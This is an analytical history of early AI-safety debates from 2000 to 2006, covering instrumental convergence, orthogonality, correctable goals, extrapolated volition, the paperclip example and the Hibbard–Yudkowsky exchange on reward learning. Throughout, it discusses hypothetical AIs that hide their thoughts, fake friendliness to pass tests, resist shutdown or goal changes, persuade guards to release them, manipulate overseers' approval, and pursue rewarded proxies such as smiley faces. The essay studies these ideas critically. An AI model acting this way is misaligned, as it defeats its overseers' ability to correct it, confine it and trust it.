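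This changes several of the arguments from 2000. xgl had dismissed self-interest as an evolved adaptation, but the chess robot protects its own existence without any evolutionary history or love of life. It also has a reason to spread, as Leitl expected, but not to diversify, because a copy with a different goal would compete with it for resources. On that point the argument favours Yudkowsky. Reeves had asked why an AI would take so much trouble over people, and Omohundro would answer that they control resources and can switch it off.

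Yudkowsky later called this idea "instrumental convergence." His definition, which the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on Econlib (2016), uses the example of an AI that makes paperclips and would make fewer of them if it left a person alive. The AI would also try to persuade its programmers that it was friendly and would hide its real thoughts from them. If he is right, almost any goal would give a capable AI a reason to pass the tests, so Molloy's breeder would face pretenders with many different goals.

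Cooperation may be useful for almost any goal too. In the comments on *Ben Goertzel*, a page about Goertzel's 2010 essay, one participant argued that an AI without empathy would miss tremendous opportunities for mutual gain. When another asked how much empathy he had for an *E. coli* bacterium, he said he had none, because he couldn't play games of mutual gain with it. This amounts to conceding Leitl's point about the ant colony, because an AI would then cooperate with people only while they had something to offer.

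The main objection to Omohundro is that his argument applies to only one kind of system, though he claimed that the drives would appear in advanced AI of any design. A chess program can play better than any human without ever acting to protect its power supply, because it searches only for moves on the board, and making it stronger at chess doesn't widen that search. The drives appear only if the system also models the world outside the game, includes itself in that model and pursues results far enough ahead for extra resources to be worth the effort of getting them. Even then, a limited goal or a strong aversion to harming people could outweigh the drives. Omohundro's definition allows for such counteracting goals, but the two sides disagreed about how hard it is to supply them.

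Someone who accepts this objection may still expect people to build the dangerous kind of system, because a narrow search also limits what a machine can do for its owner. A company that wants a machine to run a warehouse for a year needs one that plans around interruptions, and switching the machine off would interrupt its plan too.

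## 2000–2004: the case that safety has to be designed in

In September 2000 the Extropians had not settled where a machine's goals would come from if neither evolution nor logic supplied them. Over the next four years Yudkowsky adopted the answer Bostrom had given him in 1998, that the builders must supply them. He also came to think that builders who got the goals wrong would probably kill everyone.

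### A worry about the donor

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalled that in 2000 he still thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right if anything was right. He had ignored the possibility that nothing was. Then it occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. Those people would have a reason to oppose his project now and back a rival that protected them. On his own premises he could dismiss their preference, because in a meaningless world it wouldn't be right to respect it either. But their opposition could delay the superintelligence in the case he cared about, where life does have meaning.

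Yudkowsky also considered Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and presumably wanted to stay alive. He did not want Atkins to regret what he was funding, so he began working out how to give an AI a fallback morality in case pure logic gave it no motives. He thought he was fixing a minor flaw. He wrote that this was the first time he had thought technically about putting a morality into a machine.

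For the next year or so, Yudkowsky treated Friendly AI as a contingency plan. He explained in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that having a fallback made the main plan easier to doubt, because he could admit a 10% chance, and later a 20% chance, of having been wrong without ever admitting that he *was* wrong. He gave up his 1999 idea of an open-source "Manhattan Project" for self-modifying AI, but he still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had enough money.

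The break came, according to *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), while he was trying to write a science-fiction story. The plot involved a physical effect that, without any thinking, forced a certain outcome and therefore whatever led up to it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an *optimization process*, a definition that doesn't require those possibilities to be good.

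He then concluded that his 1997 AI design would have wiped out the human species for nothing. The AI would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. The design does seem to lead to that outcome, because an AI still searching for its real goal can always use more resources.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky dated this realisation to late 2002. He decided he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. Until then, he wrote, he had acknowledged the risk of failure only in the way that teenagers who don't wear seat belts acknowledge that a car crash could kill them.

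### Memory and the archive

Yudkowsky wrote these posts six to eight years after the events, as lessons in how to give up a belief. He admitted in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he couldn't stand reading his old writing and was not sure of the order of events, or even the year. A commenter thought most of the change had happened about a year earlier, and remembered feeling intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out.

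They may have had different changes in mind. By September 2000 Yudkowsky was already telling the Extropians that an AI would get its friendliness from its programmers, unless an objective morality overrode it. He took much the same position in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a statement of belief for people working towards the Singularity. In the April 2001 revision, he recalled having once been sure that superintelligent meant super-ethical, adding "probably true" in brackets, but thought the invention of Friendly AI had made things "a bit more complicated". He also wrote that even if every superintelligence was certain to exterminate humanity, creating one might still be a goal all of humanity could share. This fits his later account of a contingency plan. By then he had taken up safety as a task but had not yet rejected the old plan.

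The archive matches the 2008 account less well on two points. In December 1998, Paul Hughes had already raised the thought that troubled Yudkowsky in 2000, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it. He seems to have taken it more seriously once the person who might want to survive was the institute's main donor.

He also wrote in 2008 that his 2001 self did not know whether a superintelligence could turn everything into paperclips. Yet he had told the list in 2000 that an AI might use people for spare parts, and in 2001 he discussed an AI that destroys humanity to settle the Riemann Hypothesis. He could describe the disaster some time before he believed in it, and he says roughly the same in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

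The late 2002 date is hard to check. A commenter on that post quoted a message of 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky offered his ideas on enhancing human intelligence to anyone with at least a hundred million dollars a year to spend. He also defended the institute's focus on AI by pointing out that computers kept getting faster. He could have written the message just before or just after the realisation.

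### Reversing the goal

A short argument supports the position he reached. Suppose there is an objective morality and a machine knows it perfectly. Write V(*o*) for the true moral value of an outcome *o*, and P(*o* | *a*) for the probability that action *a* leads to it. The machine works out

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

for each action open to it, adding up over all the possible outcomes, and takes the action with the highest result. Now somebody changes V to −V and leaves everything else alone. The machine will take the action that used to have the lowest result.

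For example, the machine may have three ways of running a city's water supply, and predict that the first will cause no deaths, the second 50 and the third 5,000. The original machine chooses the first and the altered one chooses the third. Both make the same predictions and search the options equally well. The altered machine also has the same knowledge of morality as the original, and uses it to do the worst thing it can. Yudkowsky made the general point that connecting a model of actions and their outcomes to any goal produces a system that will steer the future toward that goal.

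If people can build a machine like this, skill at prediction and planning does not guarantee good goals, even if moral truths exist and the machine knows them. That is enough to refute his 1996 claim that every mind able to question its goals would end up with the same goal. It also supports the second premise of the argument for danger, that intelligence does not by itself determine goals. But this reasoning proves only that a superintelligence could be good or bad. It does not show which kind a competent team would be likely to build.

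The argument also assumes that a machine keeps its goals separate from its beliefs about the world. The change of sign must affect only what the machine ultimately wants. If it also reversed the machine's preference for accurate beliefs, the machine would seek false ones and fail at all its goals, including evil ones. A mind whose values and understanding developed together might have no single place to make the change. A moral realist can also object that the altered machine isn't fully rational, as realists do in response to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.

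A commenter called Roko denied that every mind is an optimizer of the kind Yudkowsky described, and offered his own mind as a counterexample. He had seen no evidence that minds which modify themselves tend to become optimizers, and he thought it dangerous to commit to building one. Others replied that any behaviour maximises something. A program that forever alternates between state A and state B, for example, maximises alternation. Roko answered that on so broad a definition every agent is trivially a maximiser. He was right, and a description that fits every possible agent can't be used to predict what a particular one will do. Yudkowsky agreed that people are not strictly maximisers, but maintained that "the insight is the insight". Roko's objection doesn't defeat the reversal argument, which depends on only one possible design, but any forecast about real AGIs requires evidence about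 the designs people will actually use.

### Minds in general

Yudkowsky published his main work on safety, *Creating Friendly AI*, in June 2001, before the final break. Drexler and Goertzel both praised it, though Goertzel later rejected much of the institute's case. The nearly book-length work opens with the stories people tell about AIs. Some people imagine AIs as enemies and worry about how to keep them enslaved. Others imagine them as allies who share people's interests, or as comrades whose affection may or may not last. Yudkowsky traced all of these stories to the social instincts of the people telling them.

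He regarded the human mind as one special case among possible minds, and extended his 2000 argument that resentment and selfishness are products of evolution. The same reasoning removes the usual grounds for expecting a machine to feel gratitude or pity. Any trait the builders want in the machine has to have a specific cause, and they can't count on it to come with intelligence.

Yudkowsky also wanted designers to change what they meant by caution. A conservative forecast of a toll bridge's revenue might assume half the expected traffic, but a conservative engineer designing the bridge would assume ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. He thought the designer of an AI should reason like the engineer, and he listed pairs of assumptions, some of which follow.

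| Easier assumption | Assumption to design for |
|---|---|
| The AI improves itself slowly and needs human help | It redesigns itself quickly, with no human input |
| People can observe its thinking and know that it is Friendly | It could probably hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried |
| Among many AIs, serious harm would need a majority | One unfriendly AI among millions can do severe damage |
| The programmers have fully understood the problem | The programmers make fundamental philosophical errors |

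He gave a rough calculation in support. An AI that controls traffic puts a few million lives at risk, while a superintelligence puts billions at risk, so a 0.1% chance of building a superintelligence should count as much in planning as the certainty of building a traffic controller. He did not take the arithmetic literally, and it can justify only preparing for the extreme case. He also thought the extreme case was the most likely one, but his engineering advice does not depend on that forecast.

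He wrote that if the first program to take off is stupid enough, perhaps no programming or training could give it lasting goals, even with this kind of caution. He also thought that evolving populations of AIs, as Molloy and others had proposed, would make Friendliness substantially harder to achieve.

### Neither laws nor guards

Yudkowsky thought that writing lists of prohibitions, like the laws in Asimov's stories, was the obvious way to make an AI safe but the least important part of the problem. A list would cover only the cases the programmer had foreseen, and an AI that simply obeyed it couldn't notice a mistake in it. He understood why people wanted a rule that no AI may ever kill a human, since any exception creates a loophole. But he asked about a doctor who gives a lethal injection to a terminally ill patient who has requested it with full understanding. People disagree about that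 case, and the rule leaves out much of the thinking they use to argue about it.

The other obvious way was to restrain the AI by force. Yudkowsky ruled out any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such a method may work well for a time and will then fail completely. He thought designers should assume that nobody can hold an AI against its will. More fundamentally, he argued that a team that has to stop an AI from pursuing its goals has already given it the wrong ones. He wanted the AI and its programmers to be on the same side, though he still wanted safety equipment, including a hardware "flight recorder".

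But an AI can oppose its makers without resenting them, as Omohundro later argued with his chess robot. A team can safely drop the adversarial attitude only if the AI's goals are right or the AI wants the team to correct them. Yudkowsky considered programmer error "nearly certain", so he could not count on the goals being right and needed an AI that wanted to be corrected.

### A goal that the AI treats as a draft

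Yudkowsky divided the work of making an AI friendly into three problems. *Content* is getting the AI to make a particular decision correctly. *Acquisition* is getting it to learn what is friendly. *Structure* is getting it to want to learn. More intelligence helps with content and acquisition, which resemble other problems in AI, but it doesn't help with structure, because an AI that doesn't want to become friendly will use its intelligence for something else.

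To address the structural problem, he proposed an AI that treats its current goal as an approximation of the real one, which is what the programmers were trying to describe. Their words and code are evidence of what they meant. He called this "external reference semantics" because the goal refers to something outside the AI, which the AI may have misunderstood.

A traffic controller can show the difference this makes. (The example and its figures are only an illustration.) The programmers tell it to minimise accidents. Closing every road would do that. If the AI takes the instruction as its final goal, it closes the roads, and it treats the programmers who protest as an obstacle. Suppose instead that it gives a 90% probability that they meant exactly what they said, and 10% that they also wanted people to be able to travel. Closing the roads is worth +100 in the first case and −10,000 in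 the second. The expected value is

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −910.

The AI asks first because asking takes almost no effort. It has no reason to resist when the programmers correct it, because the correction brings it closer to what it was already aiming for.

Yudkowsky thought that with such a structure, mistakes in content would be small risks. In principle, the programmers might not even need a worked-out theory of ethics, because they could answer the AI's questions on gut instinct and let it generalise from their answers. He stressed the word "might", because an AI without strong initial ideas about what to absorb could go wrong in several obvious ways.

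That bracketed reservation is more serious than it looks. If the AI takes "what the programmers meant" to be whatever they say when asked, it can pressure them into giving the answer it wants, and if it takes the phrase to mean whatever they would approve of, it can manipulate what they approve of. Corrections can't repair the part of the AI that decides what counts as a correction, so that part has to be right from the start. Bostrom's 1998 proposal had the same problem. Yudkowsky's design greatly reduces how much the programmers have to get right the first time, but doesn't eliminate it.

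### From hope to alarm

In 2001 Yudkowsky favored a cautious approach to design but was fairly hopeful about the result. He advised designers not to give up too soon, because preparing for the worst might take less effort than they expected. He thought Friendliness should survive damaged hardware and any number of programming errors, and he did not think this would be very hard once a self-modifying AI was writing the code. He hoped people would look back and say they had won "cleanly, easily, and with plenty of safety margin".

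Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) sounded very different, though he again divided the task into three parts. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal stable while an AI rewrites itself was relatively straightforward in theory, and that choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hard part was designing a framework for a goal that "doesn't automatically wipe out the human species".

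He gave two examples of how the hard part can go wrong. In one, people press a reward button whenever the AI pleases them, and the AI ends up covering the solar system with ever-larger numbers recording its total reward. In the other, programmers train an AI to make humans smile, an aim close to Hibbard's proposal to base an AI's values on human happiness, and it fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. In each example, the AI does what the training rewarded rather than what its trainers wanted. Nobody can tell the difference during training, when the AI can affect only a few people in a room.

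He compared this with what he called the easier problem of wiping out humanity. To do that, a team only has to find a few techniques that work, without understanding why, and combine them into something that improves itself. It can use directed evolution, which keeps no fixed target, or build an AI with a perfectly stable goal but misunderstand what that goal is. It can also wait for faster computers, which reduce the skill needed to cause extinction but don't help with Friendliness. He now asked whether humanity could put up a "non-pathetic" defence.

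Yudkowsky's estimate of the difficulty changed between 2001 and 2004 because he had found a fatal flaw in his own earlier design and could see the same flaw in other people's. He had no new experiments, and nobody had an AGI to test. The flaw is a reason to distrust designs that nobody has examined closely, but it is much weaker evidence about how often a team that builds, tests and revises would fail.

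Most of the 2004 paper concerns the second problem, what a Friendly AI should do. Yudkowsky began with an example in which Fred must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his *volition* is box B, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. An AI could therefore obey Fred by giving him box A and still fail to help him.

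Yudkowsky proposed that the first superintelligence should work out the volition of humanity as a whole. Roughly, it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might count for more than a weak, confused one among 60%, so this would not be a majority vote. He also wanted it to be easier to stop something than to start it. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it should probably prevent them from destroying the cheesecake that exists. If humanity's wishes turn out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, a young AI should leave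 the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

The proposal kept part of Yudkowsky's 1998 view. He still expected the right answer to surprise people, and still wanted a greater mind to find it. But the mind would now look for the answer in human beings, so the plan no longer needed objective morality to exist. No one knows whether people's wishes would agree after so much extrapolation. Yudkowsky thought too many people enjoyed arguing about this part of the proposal. Until someone solved the technical problem, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome.

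### Bostrom and the paperclips

Bostrom made a similar argument for academic readers. *Existential Risks* (2002), his survey of the ways humanity might end, includes a badly programmed superintelligence whose makers might mistakenly turn a subgoal into a supergoal. His example was close to the Riemann case.

A year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he used paperclips as his example instead. He thought it perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. A well-meaning team could produce one by making a big mistake in its goal system. The superintelligence would then turn the Earth, and after that more and more of space, into paperclip factories.

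Bostrom thought that reaching human-level AI would be much harder than going from there to superintelligence, so the last stage might take days, and the first superintelligence might then have no rival. Like Vinge, he thought that a machine confined to an isolated computer might persuade someone to release it. He cited as evidence Yudkowsky's "AI Box" experiment, in which Yudkowsky played the AI in a text conversation and tried to persuade a volunteer to let him out. Bostrom called this evidence preliminary, and a few role-played conversations can't establish much about how real guards would behave.

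Bostrom also argued, as Omohundro later would, that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep its goal, and he found this reassuring. He pointed out that a "friend" who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend, so a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately stop being friendly. He admitted that people may have no clear top goal, and recommended giving a superintelligence one so that the argument would apply to it. But the argument applies equally to a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips. An explicit top goal makes the first attempt at choosing a goal permanent, even if the choice is bad, which is the danger that Yudkowsky's correctable goals were meant to avoid.

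The example takes five steps, and it uses all four premises of the argument for danger.

| Step | Premise it uses |
|---|---|
| A well-meaning team makes a mistake, and its AI ends up with the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible | Ordinary development does not reliably produce safe goals |
| The AI becomes far more intelligent and keeps the goal | Intelligence does not by itself fix goals |
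| However many paperclips it has made, more matter and energy would allow it to make more, so it tries to get all there is | Most goals, pursued with great power, leave no room for people |
| It grows too strong to stop before anyone manages to stop it | An AGI could quickly become too powerful to stop |
| It uses up the Earth, and people die because they live there | Most goals, pursued with great power, leave no room for people |

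The first step has the least support. Bostrom did not say what mistake the team makes, and no manufacturer wants as many paperclips as possible, only as many as it can sell. The third step also depends heavily on the words "as many as possible". An AI with an order for a million paperclips would have much less use for the Earth, though it could keep using resources to recount them if it cared only about being certain that it had filled the order. Testing might catch the mistake, since a factory that won't stop is hard to overlook. But a weak AI with one machine and a fixed supply of wire would appear to be doing its job well if it made as many paperclips as it could.

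So the example shows what would follow from a wrong goal and how harmless such a goal can look, but not how likely a team is to create one. Despite this danger, Bostrom concluded that the way to minimise the overall risk was to build a superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care. He thought someone would probably build one sooner or later, and like Yudkowsky in 1999, he wanted it to arrive before nanotechnology.

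### "It would know what we meant"

Many people find the paperclip story silly, with good reason. A machine that can defeat every government must understand people extremely well, so it would know that nobody who asks for paperclips wants the Earth turned into them. A machine that misses something so obvious seems too stupid to be dangerous.

Defenders of the example reply that the machine would know what its makers intended and carry on anyway, because understanding an instruction does not create a wish to follow it. A tax adviser may know exactly what parliament intended by a rule and still use the loophole, because her client pays her to reduce his bill. Similarly, the paperclip machine can use its knowledge of what its makers intended to predict when they will try to switch it off. Yudkowsky added in *Ethical Injunctions* (Yudkowsky, 2008) that the many disastrous goal designs he had seen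 generally left the AI with no desire for its programmers to fix it. The makers therefore can't rely on the machine to correct their mistake once it is intelligent enough to see it.

This answers the usual version of the objection, but the objection has a better version. If the makers wrote the paperclip goal into the code, the machine had no instruction to understand. If they asked for paperclips in English, the machine must already have had some disposition to turn requests into actions. Makers who test their product will keep the version that acts on what people mean and discard the one that takes them literally. The machine they keep should get better at doing what people mean as it understands them better, so intelligence would make it safer.

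Yudkowsky had the first kind of machine in mind. In *Morality as Fixed Computation* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he denied that anyone can build an AI's goal system around English statements. But he and Bostrom both thought a machine's understanding could help make it safe. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that people could use a superintelligence to work out what they really mean by their requests. Yudkowsky's proposals for correctable goals and extrapolated volition depend on the same idea. All three proposals need a machine that already has the goal of finding out what people mean and acting on the answer. The builders have to give it that goal while it is still too weak to understand them fully.

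A machine's builders also have to give it the right desire, not just a similar one. A machine that wants to do what people want can succeed by changing what they want. One that wants to satisfy its testers will behave perfectly for as long as they are testing it. The second premise is enough to answer the objection that understanding leads to obedience. The better objection is to the fourth premise, because it concerns which desires ordinary building and testing would give a machine. In 2004 nobody had a machine that could take an open-ended request in English and act on it, so neither side could test this.

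## 2001–2006: could an AI learn to value human happiness?

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and comes to favour whatever brings the highest total score over time. The builders decide what earns the score. Bill Hibbard thought this offered a way round the difficulty that had stopped Yudkowsky, because builders who can't write down what is good for people may still be able to reward a machine for making people happy.

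### Rewards in place of laws

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and machines far above the human level soon after. He rejected Asimov's laws because every law is ambiguous and somebody has to interpret it, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He wanted to give machines emotions instead, specifically unconditional love for all humans. By emotions he meant the values that reward or punish behaviour while a mind learns.

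The builders would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more complex machines as the source of reward, so that the complex machines scored well when people were happy and badly when they were unhappy. The complex machines would also learn to predict future happiness, much as investors use learning programs to predict share prices, and these predictions would count towards the reward.

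Hibbard saw that a machine rewarded for maximising average happiness could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He wanted the machine to have no interests of its own, since people would not understand its thoughts well enough to resolve conflicts between its interests and theirs. He thought even a wish for human company was risky, and suggested rewarding the machine when people *wanted* to be with it, so that it would try to attract them rather than force itself on them. This suggestion contains the mistake he admitted eleven years later, because a machine with such a reward gains by changing what people want.

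The plan was attractive because engineers could start on it. In May 2003, Hibbard told the SL4 list that an AI can't begin with a value such as "universal altruism", because the words mean nothing to it until it has connected them with experience, and it needs values to learn that connection. A program that recognises laughter needs no language, and he thought current or near-future technology could produce one.

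### Who owns the machine

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) used the same reasoning against *Creating Friendly AI*. He objected that only an already superintelligent AI could work out what the institute meant by friendliness, and that until then the institute left the AI's values to "programmers". He found no rigorous standard in the guidelines for words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". He also thought the institute's model of intelligence relied too heavily on reasoning and too little on learning.

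Hibbard's main complaint, dated 9 May, was that the institute neglected politics. Yudkowsky had predicted that any regulations Congress adopted would be "completely unworkable". He relied instead on the brightest researchers, who he expected would work on the most advanced projects and be the most likely to handle the safety problem. Hibbard answered that researchers would not choose the values. The most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, and the corporations and governments that owned those computers would give the AIs their own aims of profit and political or military power. They could hire the researchers, buy their ideas or seize them, as he said governments had done with research on cryptography in the 1970s. They could also interpret any term the institute left undefined in whatever way suited them.

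The four-premise argument for danger doesn't cover Hibbard's scenario, in which the machine may work exactly as its owners intend and everyone else suffers as a result. His technical proposal doesn't prevent this, because a company could just as easily reward its machine for the happiness of shareholders. He therefore also needed a law specifying whose happiness would count.

### Prohibit, permit or regulate

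On 26 May, Hibbard distinguished three policies that a government could adopt. The first was to prohibit AI, which Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had called for in his April 2000 *Wired* article "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy argued that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology were more dangerous than earlier inventions because they could copy themselves and so escape human control. He wanted society to give up all three but doubted that it would. The second policy was to leave AI unregulated, which Hibbard attributed to the institute and most SL4 subscribers. The third, his own, was to permit AI and regulate it.

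Hibbard thought a ban would fail because people would not renounce wealth without work, and because advancing technology would make outlaw projects increasingly easy to hide. The second reason seems to count against regulation too, since hidden projects could also evade inspectors. He answered that regulation would let lawful projects compete with the outlaws. Outlaws would have to conceal their computers and staff, while lawful teams could work openly, perhaps with public money on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hibbard (2005), *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, added that regulated superintelligent machines, which would not exist under a ban, could help detect the outlaws. This is a good argument for regulation over a ban, provided the lawful machines are safe.

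He expected no serious demand for regulation until machines began to surprise people with their intelligence, which he thought was decades away. He thought regulating earlier would be counterproductive. When people objected that officials were too stupid to judge AI designs, he pointed to the scientists of the Manhattan Project and said designers should have to convince the regulators, as with any dangerous technology. He had less to say about countries that refused to regulate, which he called "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would cooperate and, because they were richer, develop intelligent machines first.

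The policy depended on a slow takeoff and on inspectors being able to recognise a safe design. Hibbard expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity, partly because a mind needs long experience to develop good judgement, and he accepted that regulation would come too late in a very fast takeoff. He admitted that nobody could trace an AI's detailed thoughts, but he argued that people could make one general prediction, that it would try to satisfy its values, so an inspector would check those values. If a reward for human happiness did not produce what its designers expected, the inspector would approve a dangerous machine.

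### When smiles and happiness come apart

Yudkowsky (2006) made that objection in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom was co-editing. He circulated a draft on the mailing lists before the book came out in 2008. The draft quoted Hibbard's two-stage plan from 2001 as an example of technical failure, in which a program runs exactly as written but doesn't do what its author thinks it does.

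He illustrated the point with a story about a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. The US Army supposedly trained one to recognize photographs of camouflaged tanks, but it learned to recognize cloudy days because the tank photographs happened to show cloudy weather. The story may be a legend, but the argument doesn't depend on it. He then asked whether an AI with Hibbard's reward would fill the galaxy with "tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces", an image he had used in 2004.

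For example, suppose the trainers show a machine many scenes and label each one "reward" or "no reward". They want it to learn the rule in the second column below, but two other rules fit their examples equally well.

| Scene | Someone is happy | A human face is smiling | A smile shape is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Training:* a child laughs at a joke | yes | yes | yes |
| *Training:* a man scowls at a bill | no | no | no |
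| *Training:* an empty boat | no | no | no |
| *Later:* a prisoner smiles on command | no | yes | yes |
| *Later:* a contented woman reads, straight-faced | yes | no | no |
| *Later:* a drawing of a smile, too small to see | no | no | yes |

The training scenes don't show which rule the trainers have in mind. The machine earns full marks with any of them, so the trainers see no error. The rules give different results only in the later scenes, which a powerful machine can produce itself. If it has learned the last rule and each smile shape earns the same reward, people are an inefficient way to get smiles. For illustration, if a drawing weighed a billionth of a gram, the matter in one 70-kilogram person would make 70 trillion drawings.

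In an email of 12 June 2006, Yudkowsky gave a similar example with two lists. The training list has three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". The second list has eighteen new items, including two human smiles, three smiley faces, and some galaxies and nanofactories. The trainers want a plus for only the two human smiles, but giving one to all five smiling things fits the training list just as well. There are 2¹⁸, or 262,144, ways to sort the eighteen new items into two groups, and the training labels alone rule out none of them. A learning program's design determines which items it treats as similar, and therefore how it sorts them.

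### The exchange of June 2006

Hibbard replied to the draft on 5 June, saying that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He argued that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, people could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by tiny smiley faces. He also said that he had replaced the 2001 plan with a better one, and that Yudkowsky should criticise that instead.

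Hibbard's first complaint was fair but limited. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) pointed out that even a simple network can learn to tell a smiley face from a human face, so trainers need only include some smiley faces among the "minus" examples. But they would have to anticipate the smiley faces, along with wax dummies, recorded laughter and whatever else a superintelligence might invent. Yudkowsky answered on 6 June that the army's network was only an illustration of a general fault in this kind of learning. A network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake if it had learned from the same photographs. Early on, the AI can't cover the galaxy in smiley faces, so nobody teaches it that they don't count, and by the time it can, the trainers' frowns are too few to matter.

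The next day Hibbard asked Yudkowsky to say which failure reinforcement learning had to produce, one of intelligence or one of friendliness. He thought the example confused the two, because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to distinguish a drawing from a person. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later essay that discusses their debate, similarly objects to the "strange definition of 'intelligence'" in Muehlhauser's arguments.

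Yudkowsky said he meant a failure of friendliness, and argued that Hibbard had conflated telling two images apart with deciding whether they belong in the same category. Any machine can tell a smiley face from a human smile because their pixels differ, but it might still put them in the same category, since the categories are not in the images. He argued that if the army had wanted to detect cloudy days and the network had learned to detect tanks, people would have called that result stupid instead.

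Yudkowsky was right about the 2001 design. Its recogniser defined what earned reward, rather than only informing the machine about what was valuable, and the builders fixed it in place before the machine became intelligent. Like the paperclip machine, this machine could know what people meant and still collect its reward from smiley faces. Hibbard agreed that values and intelligence are independent, so he could not count on greater intelligence to correct the machine's values.

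Yudkowsky told Hibbard that the proposal would destroy the world if someone implemented it, but his two lists show only that good results in training don't guarantee good results later. He gave no estimate of how often a well-trained machine would choose a disastrous rule. He complained, correctly, that Hibbard could escape any criticism by appealing to some better algorithm without describing it. But without that description, nobody could prove that the plan had to fail.

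### Relearning from people

Hibbard's newer plan, from a 2004 conference paper, dropped the hard-wiring. One set of learning processes would recognise humans and their happiness, and would earn reward when humans agreed with its judgements. Another set would learn how to act, and would earn reward for producing happiness as the first set currently recognised it. The machine would go on relearning from people as they and their world changed. (Developers now train language models partly on human ratings, a related idea.)

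Yudkowsky saw "no relevant difference" between the two plans. He wrote that if the reward came from human agreement, the machine might build tiny molecular speakers that chirped their approval. Hibbard replied on 15 June that people nearly always agree about what a human is, and would certainly agree that a molecular smiley face is not one. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine rewarded for classifying things as people do would learn that consensus.

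Yudkowsky dismissed the new plan too quickly. Unlike a machine with a fixed recogniser, one that keeps asking people can correct a mistake its trainers did not foresee. If it showed people a smiley face and asked whether this was a happy human, they would say no, and the machine would stop getting reward for the drawing. The plan therefore answers the smiley-face example as long as the machine asks honestly and listens to the right people.

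Hibbard did not show that it would. Under the 2004 plan, the humans whom the machine currently recognises decide who else is human. If the machine recognises everyone correctly at first, their judgements can keep it accurate. But if it ever counts a million compliant dolls as human, those dolls can decide that a million more are human too. Bostrom's democratic override and Yudkowsky's correctable goals had the same weakness. The builders no longer have to define happiness correctly before the machine becomes powerful, but they still have to define what counts as a valid answer, which is probably easier.

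Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a strong version of the proposal and listed six conditions for it. Among other things, the machine would recognise emotions as accurately as any human, count a dead person as maximally unhappy so that it gained nothing by killing unhappy people, and give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*, because he thought the conditions did not bear on how the machine would come to classify things correctly. He did not say what would go wrong if the conditions were met. An answer would have been useful, since Hibbard had asked him to address the strongest case.

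Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what an argument for safety had to show. Hibbard did not believe anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and said that "more likely" was about as good as it gets. He understood Yudkowsky to want a proof that certain features of a design would never change. By Hibbard's standard, relearning can count as progress even though it may fail. But neither man could say how much more likely it made a friendly outcome, which matters to anyone who thinks a single failure means extinction.

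### What people say they want

Robin Lee Powell, another SL4 subscriber, raised the most damaging objection to the strong version. A machine rewarded for happiness, he wrote, could find the pleasure centres in people's brains and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied on 8 June that he had already ruled this out in his 2005 paper by making the reward long-term life satisfaction, not immediate pleasure. He argued that the machine, like people, would recognise that kind of satisfaction in someone who is active, has love and meaningful work, and enjoys intelligent conversation, but not in someone with an electrode in the brain.

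Hibbard then asked why a machine that understood people as well as Powell did would do something to them that they clearly would not want. "Because *I* care about what people say they want," Powell answered, arguing that Hibbard's AI cared only about what made them happy. Hibbard replied that the machine would take people's words into account because they are a very important part of how people express their emotions.

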